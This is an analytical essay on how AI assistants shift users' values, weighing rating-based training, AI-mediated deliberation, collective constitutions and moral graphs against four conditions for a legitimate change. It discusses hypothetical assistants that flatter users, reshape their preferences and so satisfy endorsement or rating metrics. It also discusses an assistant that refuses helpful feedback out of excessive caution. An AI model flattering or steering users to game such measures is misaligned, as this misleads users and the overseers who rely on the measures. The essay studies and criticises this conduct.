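Suppose a user wants to feel good about her plans and also wants them to succeed. With a frank assistant, the conflict between these preferences might measure 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 over three months, as she gets used to correction. With an agreeable one, it might measure 0.4, 0.1 and 0, because she stops caring whether her plans succeed. If every month counts equally, the totals are 0.8 and 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.6 would exclude the frank assistant and admit the agreeable one. The formula measures how much the preferences conflict but not which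 one gave way, so an assistant can satisfy it by weakening the preference that mattered more.

The second constraint, reflective endorsement, concerns how the person judges the trajectory at the end:

*J*_refl(τ) = *D*_refl(τ; θ_*T*) ≤ ε_refl.

*D*_refl is high if, by her final preferences θ_*T*, she would rather some readily available part of the history had gone differently. But the AI has helped shape those preferences. The agreeable users would look back with hardly any dissatisfaction, and so would someone who had lost all interest in her old friends.

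Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. That would filter out brief enthusiasm, but the assistant could have influenced the person's preferences throughout the period. It would help more to also judge the trajectory by her initial preferences, and to tell her how the change came about before asking for her final judgement. Designers could do this without adopting the unanimity rule of Carroll and colleagues, which also counts outlooks she will never hold.

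The other three constraints are:

- Bounded influence: at each step and in total, the AI may move a person's preferences only a limited distance from where they would have gone under a baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

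Bounded influence wouldn't distinguish between the two assistants if both changed their users by the same amount. Epistemic integrity is more useful, because an assistant that praises every plan is likely to leave people with more mistaken beliefs about their plans. But this constraint only forbids increasing users' errors, so if users already mistakenly believe that the assistant weighs their plans carefully, the company can satisfy it without correcting them.

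Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances, the measures and the baseline open, and they describe their constraints as one possible set. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Under their framework, a company must state how much influence it intends to allow, but it would still need the evidence in the records to learn whether that influence gave people better values.

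### Training on user ratings

Training on ratings has the fewest steps of the processes in use. Users rate conversations, a preference model learns from their ratings, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with that model. Developers now combine this with other methods, including training on examples that AI models write from a set of principles.

*Who's in Charge?* includes a year of rated conversations with Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions rose, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, different people were leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in the assistant. Following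 the same volunteers throughout would at least have ruled out a change in who was rating.

Ratings do not test the need condition, because a thumbs up does not record what the user needed or what else might have met that need. They also do not test the transition condition, because they record only the user's current view. A company that cites ratings in its own defence fails the power condition when the assistant taught users the standard they use to rate it.

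On personal questions, ratings probably fail the sensitivity condition too, because users rated potentially distorting conversations above average. A company could improve on this by asking for a second rating a month later, when more users would know whether the advice was right. However, feedback on values often takes longer than that.

Developers could also evaluate a conversation by how it changed people's views instead of whether they liked it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers record the participants' opinions before and after.

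Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans give their views on policy proposals, talk to one of six AI models, and give their views again. A quarter talked only about travel. Across 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots, the conversations about policy tended to move average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. The conversations about travel showed no such pattern.

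The polls took place before any of the tested models existed, so those models did not shape the standard that the polls offer. But the resemblance is only partial. Deliberation reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. One likely reason is that people who talk to a chatbot don't have to face anyone who disagrees with them. Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match their benchmark, since a model could produce the same shifts by different means.

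### Deliberation with an AI mediator

The best-known attempt to help groups deliberate with AI is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

1. Up to five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
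2. A language model drafts a number of statements, perhaps 32, that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best candidates.
4. The participants rank these candidates themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, the participants rank those, and they finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

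The process takes about 15 minutes per question. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all UK residents. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, report that groups were less divided afterwards and that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also report an analysis that found no relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs.

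The Habermas Machine partly meets the need condition. People who have to act together needed some common ground before anyone built the machine, but that need doesn't determine what they should agree on. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. A clear account of why a group disagrees may sometimes serve it better than consensus, and Tessler and colleagues say such a system could also write one.

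The machine comes closer to meeting the transition condition than ratings do, because participants write down their opinions and reasons beforehand and can criticise the result. However, their approval of a statement does not establish that they personally believe it, because Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of the conversation. To apply the condition, researchers would have to ask participants whether their own values had changed, and why.

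The power condition is also only partly met. People vote on the results, but they choose among statements that an AI wrote and selected using models its developer trained. Feeling no pressure is weak evidence of not being influenced, since people often don't notice influence. Those who take part may also be unusually trusting. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. These sceptics are among the people whose approval would count most.

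The sensitivity condition remains untested, because the machine's designers chose to focus on combining opinions fairly and set aside whether they were well informed. A group could agree on a statement that rests on a shared mistake. Researchers could learn more by giving matched groups mediators with opposing instructions.

Tessler and colleagues suggest a way to include many more people. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, each table would produce a statement, and the system would combine the statements ten at a time until one remained. Everyone could inspect the intermediate statements, which would make the process easier to check. But a resident who accepted her table's statement might reject the final one, so the organisers should ask her about both.

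Later systems use AI at other stages. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured people's opinions before and after they reflected with an AI, and again after a group discussion. The AI-guided reflection moved opinions by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.30 for a static version and 0.24 in the control group. The control group's opinions then moved more during the discussion. The three measurements showed when people changed their minds, but the researchers acknowledge that the early change could reflect either careful thought or steering by the AI.

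*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion takes more time than most people have. Representatives could include the views of many people who would otherwise say nothing. But a representative may accept a change that the person it represents has never considered. To meet the transition condition, she would have to consider the reasons for the change and accept them herself.

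### Constitutions and moral graphs

Developers can also ask the public which values an assistant should follow. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with a collective constitution. People submitted short statements on the platform Pol.is and voted on each other's. The organisers turned the statements with the broadest support across groups into a list of principles. A model then compared possible answers by those principles, and Anthropic trained an assistant on the comparisons.

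A collective constitution meets the power condition fairly well, because people can vote without relying on anything the assistant has told them. It provides little evidence on the other conditions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that the collected statements included "The AI should be fun." Such a statement doesn't identify a need. The votes show what people think now, so they don't test the transition condition, and support from different groups shows that an idea is widely popular, not that it is right.

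Klingefjord and colleagues propose collecting reasons as well, in a structure they call a moral graph:

1. A participant chooses a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking ChatGPT for advice about an abortion.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what an assistant should consider, and asks what she has paid attention to in similar choices of her own. It then drafts a "values card", which she can edit.
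3. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one participant's value to another's.
4. Participants say whether the person in each story became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation.
5. PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, identifies the values with the strongest support.

In a trial of this process, 500 Americans produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Each participant later saw her own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly. In surveys, participants rated the process more favourably than a comparable group rated the method used for collective constitutions.

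Of these processes, the moral graph comes closest to meeting the transition condition. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, for instance because the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with something else. That gives someone who holds the old value a reason to accept the change.

The evidence for each arrow is weaker than the definition suggests, however. GPT-4 is instructed to make the change in each story look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a capable writer might make the opposite change look plausible too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the results and suggest using people's real experiences instead. In the meantime, researchers could have GPT-4 write each story in both directions and show each participant one at random. PageRank also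 passes support along chains of arrows, so participants should judge the overall change from the first value to the last as well as each step.

The graph does not test the need condition because the interviewer filters out anything that matters to a participant only as a means to something else. If she is choosing a restaurant for a talk with an old friend, her card would include whether the place allows for an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open. This filter helps isolate what she cares about for its own sake, but it discards ordinary needs that could support the value. The interviewer already asks for stories from participants' lives, so it could record those needs separately.

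The result is mixed on the power condition. Participants can draw on experiences that have nothing to do with AI, and outsiders can trace every winning value back to what somebody said. But GPT-4 asked the questions, worded the values and wrote the stories, and its developer, OpenAI, supported the project. If OpenAI cited the graph to show that people approve of its models, it would first need to show that GPT-4 had not produced that approval.

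One result is encouraging for the sensitivity condition. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had considered or had an abortion. As more people took part, it rose towards the top of the PageRank order, though it slipped slightly in a simple vote count. If experience gives people insight, the graph may help others to recognise it. But the result covers only one value on one subject, and GPT-4 identified the relevant conversations.

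In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were still training a model on a larger moral graph and did not know whether users would prefer it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the moral graph as one of several richer, or "thick", models of value, and still describes building such models into AI systems and institutions as the main challenge. People's approval of the graph therefore does not yet show that they would approve of how an assistant trained on it would behave.

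### The verdict on the two assistants

The hypothetical company trained on ratings in both versions, but its users' circumstances differed in ways that affect every condition:

| Condition | Users who value frank correction | Users who value agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Met, as long as they value accurate correction. They needed to avoid mistakes before they had the assistant. | Not met for automatic agreement. People do need comfort and allies, but someone who can also say no serves those needs better. |
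| Transition | Met. Newcomers who resent correction also dislike the cost of their mistakes. | Not met for newcomers who want to know whether their plans are good. Some who judge themselves too harshly have reason to welcome more kindness. |
| Power | Met by users who have confirmed for themselves that the corrections helped. | Not met by users who trust the assistant's praise. Those who know it agrees with everyone, and have their own reason for wanting that, can meet it. |
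| Sensitivity | Probably met where users later learn whether corrections were right. Elsewhere, the company would need to test it. | Not met. They would have given the same ratings whether their plans were good or bad. |

The history therefore supports frank correction much better than automatic agreement, although both groups are equally satisfied. It doesn't support everything the users who received frank correction might have picked up. If they also came to enjoy sarcasm because the assistant was often sarcastic, that preference needs its own assessment.

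### When the conditions conflict

A real case may meet some conditions and fail others. Suppose a father who sees no point in sending his daughters to school talks to an assistant for some months and comes to value their education. If nothing in his earlier outlook gave him a reason to accept the change, it fails the transition condition, and the company can't say that he would have had reason to agree at the start. But his daughters needed an education before he used the assistant, and schooling still serves that need, so the need condition gives his new value good support.

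A value can also serve an old need while people's approval of it is circular. A widower who needs company may enjoy talking to an assistant every evening, but believe the conversations are good for him only because the assistant has told him so. The developer can keep providing the conversations, but it should stop citing his approval as evidence and find out whether he still sees his friends.

A company may have poor evidence that its process is reliable in general but good evidence for a particular value. Tests might show that its assistant can persuade people to value either saving or spending, so their acceptance of either value doesn't show that it is right. A family in debt still has good reason to value saving. The evidence about the family's debts should carry more weight than the evidence about the assistant, just as Kekulé's experiments carried more weight than his dream.

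Counting the conditions met would be misleading in such cases, since a clear and urgent need may matter more than several weaker considerations. The company still has to decide what its assistant should do, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily people could undo it.

Kanwal and Tran think that requirements should grow with a system's influence. A company needn't investigate why its users like numbered lists, but if they are becoming reluctant to make any decision without the assistant, it should look for evidence on all four conditions before encouraging that reluctance. Where the evidence is mixed, the company can offer the change to people who ask for it, make it easy to reverse, and see how they judge it later.

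Refusing to influence anyone isn't always the safer choice. A woman who wants to become more patient with her children may ask an assistant to point out when she is being unfair. If the assistant declines because its feedback might change her values, it prevents the sort of change Ammann wants to protect. She chose the direction herself, her children's needs existed before the assistant did, and she can stop whenever she likes.

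She may also refuse to let researchers keep her conversations or ask her about them a year later. The company then can't tell whether the assistant made her more patient or only more satisfied with herself. It should respect her refusal and treat the result as untested, because missing records aren't evidence against what she has come to value.
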